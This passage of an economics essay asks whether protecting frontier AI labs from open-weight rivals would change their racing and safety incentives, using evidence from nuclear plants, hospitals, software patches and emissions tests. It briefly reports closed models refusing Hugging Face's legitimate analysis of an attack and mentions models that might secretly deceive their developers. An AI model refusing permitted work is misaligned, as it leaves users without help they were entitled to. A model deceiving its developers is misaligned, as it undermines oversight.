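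The assumption of a single closed lab probably matters most. When several labs compete, each one's price depends on the best alternative, open or closed. If Anthropic's new model is worth $20 a day and a rival's closed model is worth $18, a free model worth $10 has little effect on what Anthropic can charge, provided the closed labs undercut each other. A ban on open-weight models would then protect less profit than the table suggests. If the closed labs don't undercut each other, the free model may be the main limit on their prices, and a ban would be worth much more to them.

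### Level firms and laggards

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, argue that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the competitors' technology is. When two firms have equally good technology, fierce competition leaves both with little profit, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that is behind would earn only an equal's profit by catching up, and fierce competition makes that profit small, so it may give up.

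Aghion and colleagues' model predicts that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. Firms have little reason to get ahead of one another when competition is weak, so in most industries they are technologically level, and more competition pushes them to innovate. Once competition is intense, level firms soon separate into leaders and laggards, and further competition mainly discourages the laggards from innovating. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted U in the patents of British companies between 1973 and 1994.

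The three leading American labs look roughly level. On the index that Willison cites, Anthropic's best model scored 58 in October, and leading models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Their desire to escape competition should therefore be strong. Removing open-weight followers wouldn't weaken it, and would mainly affect the followers themselves. If Moonshot couldn't sell to American customers, it would earn less by catching up and might try less hard, although it could still sell elsewhere and might get support from its government.

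The model assumes that when the leader takes another step, the laggard immediately copies the previous one. This fits distillation well, and it implies that a firm already ahead does no research, because another step wouldn't widen its lead. But frontier labs keep advancing even though others copy them. Copying takes months, and each lab has rivals at its own level as well as followers. The theory is also about innovation in general, so it can help predict how fast the labs will advance but not how much of their research they will devote to safety.

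### If every lab published its findings

Leading labs could in principle remove their own reason to race by publishing all capability findings at once. In Gan's three-lab example, this would have the same effect as a common rule, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent.

Publication has this effect for two reasons. First, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. That alone would reduce capability research from 50 to 0.33 per cent of computing power and the probability of catastrophe to 12 per cent. Second, publication changes how each lab weighs speed against danger, which accounts for the rest of the improvement. When labs work separately, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger its research adds. If they share their findings, its extra research helps every lab arrive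 sooner, but by only a third as much. The lab then counts a third of the benefit as well as a third of the danger, so it makes the same trade-off as the industry would as a whole.

Real releases fall well short of this. Gan notes that a lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes. In his model, a four-month head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 40 per cent. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that research. Findings published for domestic rivals also reach foreign ones, an effect the model leaves out.

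Open weights also reveal much less than Gan's model assumes. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. The developers who publish their weights are mostly followers, so the leaders learn little from them about how to advance. Gan's result therefore supports having the leaders share their research, but it doesn't show that open-weight followers slow the leaders down.

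### If protection makes the prize larger

Followers could still slow the race by making winning less valuable. Gan calculates how three labs would behave with prizes of different sizes, holding everything else fixed. The winner gets the prize on top of the ordinary business every surviving lab has, and safety again gets a fixed 5 per cent of computing power.

| Size of the prize compared with one lab's ordinary business | Prize as a share of industry value | Computing power for capability research | Safety's share of research computing | Probability of catastrophe |
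| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.25 | 8% | 37% | 49% |
| Three times as large | 0.50 | 50% | 9% | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 0.75 | 95% | 5% | 81% |

Halving the prize's share of industry value from 0.50 to 0.25 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 26 percentage points. Raising it to 0.75 increases the probability by only about 6 points, because the labs have no more computing power to divert from customers. As with Gan's other figures, the direction of these effects is more informative than the exact numbers.

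If shielding enlarged the prize and changed nothing else, the labs would therefore race faster and devote a smaller share of their research to safety. But shielding would probably also make their ordinary business more valuable, and how fast they race depends on the ratio of the prize to that business. Suppose the prize is worth three times one lab's ordinary business before shielding, which puts the racing hurdle for a month's delay at 8.3 per cent. Raising the value of the ordinary business by half would lower that hurdle to about 6.8 per cent, and the labs would slow down. Raising the prize by half instead would lift the hurdle to about 9.8 per cent, and they would speed up. Raising both by half would leave the hurdle and the labs' speed unchanged.

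Protecting labs from open-weight followers could either weaken or strengthen their incentive to race. A lab that has lost the lead sells a model much like the one the follower gives away, so it suffers first, while the leader keeps the customers who need the best model. Protection would then help trailing labs most and make losing less frightening. But followers also end the leader's price premium after a few months. Without them the premium could last longer, which would make winning more attractive.

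How much longer a ban would let the leader keep its premium depends on which competitors remain. A ban on only Chinese models would leave customers with Amazon's Ergo, and on Raschka's figures for 3 December the follower lag would rise from 93 days to 177. The leader could then keep its premium for up to three extra months, unless a closed rival caught up first. If the leading American labs stayed about as close together as they were in October, a closed rival often would, and the ban would add little to the prize for leading. It would add much more if one lab moved well ahead of the others.

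The prize in Gan's model comes from AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a few months of exclusive access to such a system gave a lab a lasting advantage, a free copy released six months later would not reduce the prize much, and banning that copy would not increase it much. Open-weight followers restrain the race most if the winner expects to make its money slowly, by selling access to a model that others will soon be able to match.

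## Whether customers reward safety when they can switch suppliers

Open-weight models make it easier for customers to leave a lab, which gives the lab a reason to provide what they want. The effect on safety depends on what customers want and how well they can judge it. Observable safety is safety that customers can judge before they buy or soon after, such as whether a model invents facts or mishandles their files. Customers can't easily judge protection against rare or distant harm, and some would prefer a lab to take fewer precautions.

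### Which customers a company listens to

In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, Spence (1975) examined a monopolist that chooses both the quality and the price of its product. An improvement is profitable if the monopolist can charge enough extra for it, which depends on how much the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy, values it. The price doesn't reflect how much the other customers value quality.

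A monopolist can supply too little quality or too much. Suppose 100 businesses subscribe to a lab's model at a single price. A safety improvement would be worth $1,000 a year to the marginal customer, the one closest to cancelling, and $5,000 to each of the others. The lab can raise its price by only $1,000 without losing anyone, so it would earn an extra $100,000 from an improvement worth $496,000 to its customers. If the improvement costs $300,000, the lab won't make it. Now suppose the marginal customer values the improvement at $5,000 and the others value it at $1,000 each. The lab can raise its price by $5,000, because the others still get more from the model than they pay. It would earn an extra $500,000, so it would spend $300,000 on an improvement worth only $104,000 to its customers.

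Competition changes which customer is marginal. If a lab has no rivals, its marginal customer is deciding whether to use AI at all, and may be a hospital or bank that worries about errors. Once good open-weight models are available, the marginal customer may instead be a software developer who wants a lower bill and cares little about guardrails. But it could also be a company considering running an open model on its own hardware to keep its data private, and competing for that company would push the lab to protect data better.

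A monopolist that sells several versions of a product has a further reason to make the basic version worse, because this discourages customers who value quality highly from trading down. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) finds that minimum standards raise the quality offered to customers who would pay least for it, without changing what those who value it most receive. Frontier labs sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones. Open-weight competition is strongest among cheap models, so it could limit this reduction in quality without regulation, but only for aspects of quality that buyers of cheap models notice.

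Competition can also draw resources away from safety work that customers can't see. Suppose $100 million spent on reliability would keep $80 million of business while a lab is protected from competition, and $150 million once customers can easily leave. The same amount spent on testing for catastrophic risks would keep no business in either case. Competition makes the reliability work profitable, and if the lab is short of chips or skilled staff, it may move them from catastrophic-risk testing to reliability. Its total safety spending could then rise even as it does less to prevent a catastrophe.

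### A model of AI providers and their clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing companies. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot with their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agency can reduce such accidents by training the model on more safety data.

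The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each client over a fee, each client decides how much training to add, and the clients compete for consumers. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents before any additional training, k is the client's own safety data and n is the provider's, including the data from the model's original training. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because general training is less useful to a client than training for its particular business. β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases.

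Competition gives each client an extra reason to invest in safety. A travel agency with fewer accidents, for example, has lower costs and can also take business from other agencies. That business is a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because other agencies lose it. Clients therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

More competitors don't necessarily produce more safety. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to clients that sell moderately similar products, with β set at 1 and the provider's training below the level the clients want. The figures are relative to the level each of two competing clients would choose.

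| Number of clients | Safety level each client chooses | Level that maximises industry profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

When a client has more competitors, it sells less, so it saves less by making each sale safer and chooses a lower level of safety. The level that would maximise industry profit falls even faster. Competition among clients can therefore produce more safety than would maximise industry profit, but less than a market with fewer clients would.

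The provider has the opposite problem. It bears no accident costs in the basic model, but clients will pay more for a safer product. Suppose another round of training would cost the provider $6 million and save ten clients $1 million each. The industry would gain a net $4 million. But if the provider and its clients split the savings equally, the provider would collect only $5 million in extra fees, so it wouldn't do the training. The clients would benefit from paying for it together, but each negotiates with the provider separately.

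Clients who do some training of their own make up for this shortfall, because each aims for a particular total level of safety. The provider's underinvestment then makes safety more expensive without making the product less safe. But a travel agency can't make up for everything. It can teach a chatbot the rules on cancellations, but it lacks both the access and the expertise to find out whether the underlying model would deceive its developers.

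In the model, if the law moves some existing accident costs from clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover them and safety investment stays the same. Making the companies pay for harm that currently falls on others usually raises investment, but can lower it if the new costs are mostly unavoidable, because the market then shrinks.

### What open-weight models change for the provider

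In an appendix, Tsoy finds that when clients can use an open-weight model instead, the provider has to lower its fees but doesn't change its safety investment. Suppose the provider's model is worth $10 million to a client, which pays half of that as a fee. Better safety would make the model worth $12 million and raise the fee from $5 million to $6 million. If the client could instead use a free model worth $6 million to it, the provider and client would split only the value above $6 million, so the fee would be $2 million without the improvement and $3 million with it. The improvement earns the provider an extra $1 million in both cases. In the earlier pricing example, a free model also left the reward for upgrading unchanged, as long as it was no better than the lab's current model.

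Tsoy reaches the same result for several competing providers, provided switching is costly enough that competition leaves them some profit. This is evidence against both accounts of protection. For ordinary errors, protection would make the provider richer without changing its willingness to invest in safety.

The result holds only if the provider stays in business and the free alternative stays the same when the provider improves its own model. Low fees could drive the provider out of business. If open-weight developers could copy the provider's safety training through distillation, each improvement would also make the alternative better, and clients would pay less for the improvement. Protecting the provider from distillation could then raise its safety investment, although copying would also make open-weight models safer.

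Clients who adopt the open-weight model generally end up less safe because they lose the provider's additional training. Open-weight competition could therefore increase accidents even if every frontier lab stayed as careful as before.

Tsoy's model covers relatively small errors that become predictably rarer as safety training increases, and whose harm falls on the companies that use the AI. Customers have more reason to pay a lab to reduce these errors than to reduce other risks. The model excludes catastrophic risks.

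### Software patches

Evidence from software suggests that competition can speed up safety work when customers can compare suppliers. The same security flaw often affects several companies' products. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used differences in how many companies shared a flaw to estimate how competition affects the time a company takes to release a patch. Companies patched faster when they shared a flaw with direct rivals, and also when they shared it with companies in other markets.

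An earlier workshop paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), found that competition for customers brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, because users could see which company responded late. The threat of disclosure brought it forward by about 24 days, because one company's patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against the products of companies that haven't fixed it. Companies with larger sales also patched sooner, by about 2.5 days for every 10 per cent of extra sales.

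*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017), however, found that web browser makers patched security flaws faster when they had fewer competitors. Across 586 flaws fixed between 2007 and 2016, the average patch took 100 days, and makers released patches about 5 days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. This difference was smaller for a browser that dominated the market. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found the same pattern in data from 2009 to 2018.

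Jo explains the result with a model in which browsers are free and some loyal users never switch. The makers divide the remaining users in proportion to how secure their browsers are. A monopolist spends nothing on security because it has no users to win. With n equal firms, each firm's security level is proportional to the square root of (n − 1)/n². Each firm provides the most security when there are two. With four firms, each provides 13 per cent less, and with eight, 34 per cent less, because each has a smaller share of users to gain. In Polborn's model of dangerous technologies, the incentive to win could also be strongest with two competitors, but it led them to loosen their restraints. Competitive pressure can improve or undermine safety, depending on whether more safety or less attracts customers.

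Jo's evidence is weaker than the number of flaws suggests. Three-quarters were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and the number of significant browsers varied only between four and eight. Jo allowed for a steady trend over time, but Microsoft's security practices could have changed for unrelated reasons at the same time as browsers entered or left the market. The two lines of research also measure different things. Arora and colleagues looked at companies with the same flaw, whose customers could easily see who was slow to fix it. Jo counted browsers, and few users would know how quickly each maker fixed its flaws.

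Outside pressure may matter more than the number of rivals. In Jo's data, flaws that security researchers made public on schedule got patches about 50 days sooner, ten times the effect of removing a competitor. Part of this difference probably arises because quick patches lead to early publication, since researchers often publish a flaw once a patch exists.

Companies may also release a product earlier if they can patch it cheaply. According to *Sell First, Fix Later*, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), a software company has an incentive to release a product with more bugs and fix it once it has more customers, since one fix serves them all. But they also find that a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. Closed AI labs can update a model for every customer at once, so the same reasoning applies to its everyday faults, though not to a flaw that causes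 irreversible harm before the lab can fix it.

### When customers want leniency

When customers can see the result of a safety check but don't want an honest one, they may take their business elsewhere, as happens with vehicle inspections. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less. But owners whose cars fail are 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and a garage can earn far more from a loyal customer's repairs than from the test.

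Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars fail, so for each extra competitor, garages passed at least one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until there were five or six competitors.

Several checks support the explanation that garages cheated to compete for customers. Competition had no such effect at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. It had almost no effect on cars from 2001 or later, whose tests are harder to manipulate, or on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around. Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones did. New companies need customers most, and in this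 market they couldn't attract them with low prices.

Credit ratings involve a similar conflict. Companies that issue bonds pay an agency to rate how likely they are to default. The companies want a high rating, but investors need an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates.

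Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to bond prices and defaults. In industries where Fitch was weak, companies with a low, "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with an "investment-grade" rating, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch was strong. Financial accounts predicted defaults equally well in both kinds of industry, so defaults were not simply harder to foresee where Fitch was strong. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profit that had made a reputation for accuracy worth protecting. Klein and Leffler similarly thought a price premium could deter cheating because it gave sellers future profit to lose.

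This result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. That challenges the claim that competition inflated ratings, but it doesn't directly show whether ratings became worse at predicting defaults. According to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition may penalise quality, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The vehicle study is stronger evidence that competition can corrupt an inspector, because it includes garages with no reason to compete and cars that are hard to pass dishonestly.

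Competition doesn't always worsen safety that customers can't see. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes research in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Few customers know how many workers a supplier injures, but injuries interrupt production and raise costs, so a firm can have a financial reason to prevent them even if its customers don't care. An AI lab has a similar reason to prevent accidents that damage its own systems, but not accidents that harm only third parties.

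### What AI customers want

A frontier lab sells its customers a tool that should work, and it also decides which of their requests are too dangerous to answer. Open-weight competition is likely to affect these two jobs differently.

| Kind of safety | Who mainly suffers if it fails | What customers can see | Likely effect of open-weight competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable work | The customer | Most errors, through use | More care |
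| Protection of customers' data | The customer | Contracts and past breaches | More care, if customers check |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Outsiders | Refusals that get in their way | Pressure to refuse less |
| Prevention of catastrophe | Everyone | Very little | No direct reward for care |

The models that companies choose suggest what they value. The House Homeland Security Committee did not list safety among the main reasons American companies use Chinese open-weight models. But these are the companies that switched, and those that care most about safety may have stayed with the closed labs. Anthropic's customers were still paying premium prices after Kimi K3 came out, but they may have been paying for better coding rather than better safeguards. A cleaner test would compare sales of two models with similar prices and abilities but different safety records.

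Open-weight models may put the most pressure on closed labs over data security. A business that runs a model on its own hardware doesn't have to send its files to another company. Closed labs can compete by promising not to train on customers' data and by letting outside auditors check their systems, but they can't fully match that privacy. A ban on open-weight models would therefore remove an option that other closed labs couldn't replace.

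Refusals resemble vehicle inspections more closely. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems, the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose, so the refusals made it less safe. A lab that loses such customers has a reason to refuse less often, but it can do that in two ways.

Suppose a lab receives a million requests a day, 100 of which are dangerous. Its filter stops 95 of those but also blocks 20,000 harmless requests. The lab could loosen the filter so that it blocks only 10,000 harmless requests but stops just 80 dangerous ones. Or it could pay for a better filter that also blocks only 10,000 harmless requests but still stops 95 dangerous ones. Ordinary customers would see the same improvement either way, and loosening the filter costs almost nothing, so competition pushes the lab towards loosening it.

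But the lab has more options than a New York garage. It can cut prices, and it can check who its customers are so that it can give security professionals help it refuses to strangers. These checks cost money but may win back business from open-weight models. If they do, competition would both raise safety spending and reduce refusals.

Customers have little reason to pay for protection against catastrophe even when they understand the risk. Suppose a testing programme would reduce the expected harm from AI by $500 million, spread evenly over eight billion people. A customer who chose the lab with that programme would gain about 6 cents, and everyone else would gain the rest whether or not they paid. Changing the number of suppliers doesn't solve this problem. Large public buyers are a partial exception, because a government can demand safeguards on behalf of people who aren't the lab's customers.

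Under a ban on open-weight models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete on reliability, and they could still win customers from one another by refusing less. But they would no longer be competing with models whose guardrails users can remove. If the closed labs kept competing hard, a ban would probably do little harm to reliability and ease some of the pressure to loosen refusals. If they stopped competing hard, customers would lose much of their power to demand the kinds of safety they can see.

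## Whether protected firms neglect safety

Economists have described three ways protection could make a firm complacent, and these have different implications for safety. The best tests come from American nuclear plants and English hospitals, where researchers measured what happened after governments introduced competition. Safety mostly held steady or improved under competition, but death rates were slightly higher where English hospitals competed mainly on price.

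### Quiet lives, slack and old products

The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Managers of a protected firm can give up some profit to avoid unpleasant work, such as closing a failing division. Safety involves a lot of unpleasant work, including telling a popular team that its model isn't ready for release. But racing to release models is hard work too, so managers who wanted a quiet life might neglect safety tests and also build dangerous models more slowly.

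Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1966 that firms rarely get as much as they could from their staff and equipment, and get even less when competition is weak. Employment contracts can't specify how hard people work, so slack builds up throughout the organisation when nothing forces the firm to cut it, even if managers don't intend it.

Slack can make safety spending a misleading measure of safety work. Suppose a lab under competitive pressure runs 100 safety evaluations a year for $1 billion. Protection lets it become less efficient, so each evaluation costs a quarter more. If the lab then raises its safety budget by 10 per cent, to $1.1 billion, it can run only 88 evaluations. But slack can also improve safety. Researchers with spare time and computing power can follow up a strange test result that a busier team would ignore, and an organisation with spare capacity can respond better to an emergency.

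Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a firm in a competitive industry. If a new product would earn $100 million a year and make the old one worthless, a monopolist already earning $60 million from the old product would gain only $40 million by replacing it. A firm in a competitive industry earns almost nothing from the old product, so it would gain nearly the full $100 million if it could stop others from copying the new one.

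This argument implies slower innovation, which might appeal to people who want more time to make AI safe. It doesn't by itself imply less safety. A monopolist would gain little from a safer model that only replaced sales of its existing one. But it would have a strong reason to take precautions that protected the $60 million it already earned, unless customers would keep buying after an accident.

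Arrow's effect also largely disappears if a strong rival could introduce the new product first. The incumbent would then lose its $60 million if it waited, so innovating would leave it $100 million better off than letting the rival go first. If a government banned open-weight models but left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competing, none of them could hold back a better model to protect sales of an old one without risking losing those sales to a rival.

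### What managers did with more protection

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) tested how managers behave when they have less to fear from investors. American states had passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from new owners who might dismiss them. Each law covered companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were, so the researchers could compare factories in the same area whose owners had different legal protection.

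Companies protected from takeovers paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. They closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer avoiding difficult decisions to expanding their companies.

This is good evidence that protection can change how managers behave, but the study didn't measure safety. If frontier labs responded the same way, they might build fewer data centres, train fewer models and put off difficult decisions about safety. But their leaders don't seem to want a quiet life. Anthropic has made very large purchase commitments, even though the trust's power over its board gives its managers some protection from investors. Open-weight competition also threatens a lab's sales more directly than its managers' jobs, so restricting it might change managers' behaviour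 less than takeover laws did.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Until the late 1990s, the utilities that owned American nuclear reactors sold electricity at regulated prices, which generally covered their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut back on safety.

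Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that changed hands with changes at those the utilities kept. This removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as better equipment or stricter rules. Hausman also took account of differences in reactor size and technology, and used four main measures of safety:

- "initiating events", in which a reactor's power changes unexpectedly because of a malfunction;
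- fires;
- serious enforcement actions by the regulator;
- workers' exposure to radiation.

All four fell at the reactors that changed hands, relative to the others. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) cautioned that the estimates were noisy because unsafe events are rare. Davis and Wolfram found that the reactors also produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points. The new owners therefore had not made them safer by running them less.

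Hausman may have greatly overestimated the improvement. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Together, the studies give little reason to think that competition made routine safety worse, but they don't firmly establish that it made reactors safer, and they can't measure the risk of a meltdown directly.

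Hausman's explanation depends more on who pays for a shutdown than on the number of competitors. Suppose a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $25 on each after running costs. A safety problem that closes it for 30 days costs an independent owner $18 million in lost profit. If regulated prices let a utility recover four-fifths of that from its customers, the utility loses only $3.6 million. A $10 million maintenance programme that prevented the shutdown would pay for itself for the independent owner but not for the utility.

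This explanation supports part of the argument for protection. Running a reactor costs much less than running the fossil-fuel plants it competes with, so the independent owners earned large profits and had a lot to lose from a shutdown. But the sales changed more than the owners' incentives, since many buyers already ran other reactors and may have been better at running them. Hausman also warned that an owner expecting to close a plant soon might skip repairs because it had little future profit to protect.

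The nuclear results are weak evidence that shielding labs from open-weight competition would make them careless. Restricting open-weight models would not give labs the regulated prices that protected the utilities. A lab that had to take a model offline after an accident would still lose sales, at least if customers could switch to another closed model.

### How prices change competition between hospitals

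Hospitals are a better test of how competition affects service quality, because patients or their doctors can choose between them. The effect depends heavily on whether hospitals can also compete on price.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a treatment costs $6,000 before the hospital spends anything on quality. The hospital's margin is what remains of the price after both kinds of cost, and it is also what the hospital gains from treating one more patient. If spending 1 per cent more on quality attracts q per cent more patients, the hospital earns the most when

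quality spending per patient = q × margin.

Competition makes patients more responsive to quality, which raises q. But if hospitals set their own prices, competition also makes buyers more responsive to price, which cuts the margin. If a 1 per cent price rise drives away p per cent of patients, the hospital's most profitable margin is its price divided by p. The figures in the table are invented.

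| | Response to price (p) | Response to quality (q) | Price | Margin | Quality spending per patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak competition | 4 | 1 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Strong competition on price and quality | 8 | 2 | $9,600 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Strong competition on price only | 8 | 1 | $8,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Strong competition on quality at a fixed price | none | 2 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

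When the price is fixed, competition raises quality spending from $3,000 to $4,000 per patient. When hospitals choose their own prices and patients become twice as responsive to both price and quality, quality spending falls to $2,400. It falls furthest when buyers can compare prices but not quality. Without fixed prices, competition could still raise quality, but only if buyers' response to quality grew enough to make up for the lower margin.

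This works only if the fixed price covers the cost of treatment. If the government paid only $5,500 for the treatment in the example, the hospital would lose money on every patient and have a reason to drive patients away.

### England's two hospital markets

The National Health Service (NHS), which provides free care in England, has tried both kinds of competition. In 1991 the government created an "internal market" in which local health authorities and some family doctors bought hospital care for patients. Buyers could negotiate over price and quality but knew little about quality. The government didn't publish death rates for individual hospitals until 1999.

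*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) used those death rates to compare hospitals with more and fewer rivals nearby. Death rates among heart-attack patients were slightly higher at hospitals with more rivals. The gap between a hospital with relatively strong competition and one with relatively little was about a fifth of the typical variation between hospitals. Competitive areas are often inner cities, where patients tend to be poorer and sicker. Propper and colleagues adjusted for this, but a comparison of different places can't completely rule it out as an explanation.

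*Competition and quality*, a later study by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, also used changes in competition over time. It found the same relationship between competition and deaths, and it found that waiting times fell where competition was stronger. The researchers concluded that hospitals had improved waiting times, which buyers could see, by neglecting kinds of quality that nobody measured.

The second market began in 2006. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, and the government paid hospitals a fixed price for each procedure. Hospitals that attracted more patients earned more money, but they couldn't compete on price. The government also gave patients more information about waiting times and, from 2007, about death and infection rates.

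*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared the same hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform applied everywhere, but it could create competition only where patients had several hospitals within reach. The researchers measured market concentration by adding up the squares of hospitals' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four equal hospitals. They used shares predicted mainly from where patients and hospitals were, because actual shares could make a good hospital that attracted many patients appear to face little competition.

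After the reform, a 10 per cent lower concentration index was associated with a 2.5 per cent fall in heart-attack deaths, or about a third of a percentage point from an in-hospital death rate of 13.2 per cent. Deaths after discharge showed a similar pattern, so hospitals had not just sent people home to die. Deaths from all causes also fell, but by much less. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect on MRSA infections or on two measures of waiting time. They also found no effect when they repeated the test for 2001 and 2003, before the reform.

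In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the records of more than 400,000 heart-attack patients. Before mid-2006, death rates were falling at about the same speed in areas with more and less competition. Afterwards, they fell faster where competition was stronger. Going from two equal hospitals to four was associated with an extra fall in the death rate of 0.39 percentage points a year.

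The hospitals that faced more competition became safer without spending more. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect on total operating costs or spending per patient, and patients went home slightly sooner. This fits Leibenstein's account, in which pressure makes an organisation get more from the same resources. Hospital budgets alone would not have shown the improvement. If AI labs responded in the same way, open-weight competition could make them safer without raising their safety spending.

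### Safety that patients didn't choose

Heart-attack patients don't compare hospitals, since an ambulance takes them to the nearest one. Hospitals competed for patients with planned operations, yet emergency care improved too. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to better management throughout the hospital. They cite a study by Bloom and colleagues in which a large improvement in a hospital's management score was associated with a heart-attack death rate 0.66 percentage points lower.

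Competition for visible quality can therefore improve safety that customers don't see, if the same people and systems produce both. At an AI lab, better monitoring, quicker responses to faults and tighter control over who can change a model would help ordinary customers and might also prevent serious accidents. Research into whether a model is secretly deceiving its developers has less in common with customer service, so it would probably benefit less. But competition can also draw effort away from hidden quality when money is tight, as it did in the hospitals of the 1990s.

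Evidence on other treatments suggests that the effect of competition on quality depends on how fixed prices are set. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler (*Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*) found that the 2006 reform saved the lives of heart bypass patients. But Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (*Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, 2020) found that public hospitals with more rivals reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. They think the regulated prices were probably responsible. Gowrisankaran and Town found that competition raised deaths among some patients in the Los Angeles area whose care the government paid for at fixed prices. According to Cooper and colleagues, Gowrisankaran and Town suggested that hospitals there were underpaid for treating heart attacks.

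Some health researchers also think the main English studies exaggerated the benefits. A critic writing for the Health Foundation, a British charity, doubted that adjusting death rates fully accounted for how sick patients were, and thought competition had a marginal benefit at best. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the evidence in the *BMJ* and questioned whether it supported government plans to extend the hospital market. The two main studies agree closely, but they examine the same reform and rely heavily on the same kind of patient, so they are stronger evidence that competition at fixed prices didn't harm patients overall than of exactly how many lives it saved.

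### What happens when hospitals merge

Studies of mergers measure the effect of losing a competitor, which is closer to what a ban on open-weight models would do. Mergers' effect on prices is clearer than their effect on safety. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016) describes a study in which American hospitals with a local monopoly charged about 15 per cent more than those in areas with at least four hospitals. An early study by Hamilton and Ho found that mergers did not change heart-attack or stroke mortality.

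In 2020 Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues published a larger study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, covering 246 American hospitals that changed owners through a merger or acquisition. Patients' ratings of their experience fell modestly compared with ratings at hospitals that kept their owners. Neither 30-day death rates nor readmission rates changed significantly.

These results suggest that losing a competitor is more likely to reduce the kinds of quality that customers notice than to make a service suddenly dangerous. But American hospitals negotiate prices with private insurers, while the government sets what it pays for older patients, so mergers can either raise or lower quality. A hospital chain may also improve a hospital it buys by bringing in better equipment or specialists.

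### Inspectors and published results

Supporters of protection can reply that hospitals and nuclear plants had regulators who made competition safe. An American company needs a licence to run a reactor, and inspectors can shut the reactor down before anyone gets hurt, so a hidden danger can immediately cost the company income. Hausman thinks the safety improvement depended heavily on this oversight and might not hold under weaker regulation.

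There is some direct evidence that licensing affects safety. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) found that American reactors whose licensing reviews had taken longer later reported fewer safety events. Regulators may have found more problems during the longer reviews, but the reactors could also have differed in other ways. Deregulation elsewhere usually left safety rules in place. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of American airlines and railways and British nuclear power that found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation.

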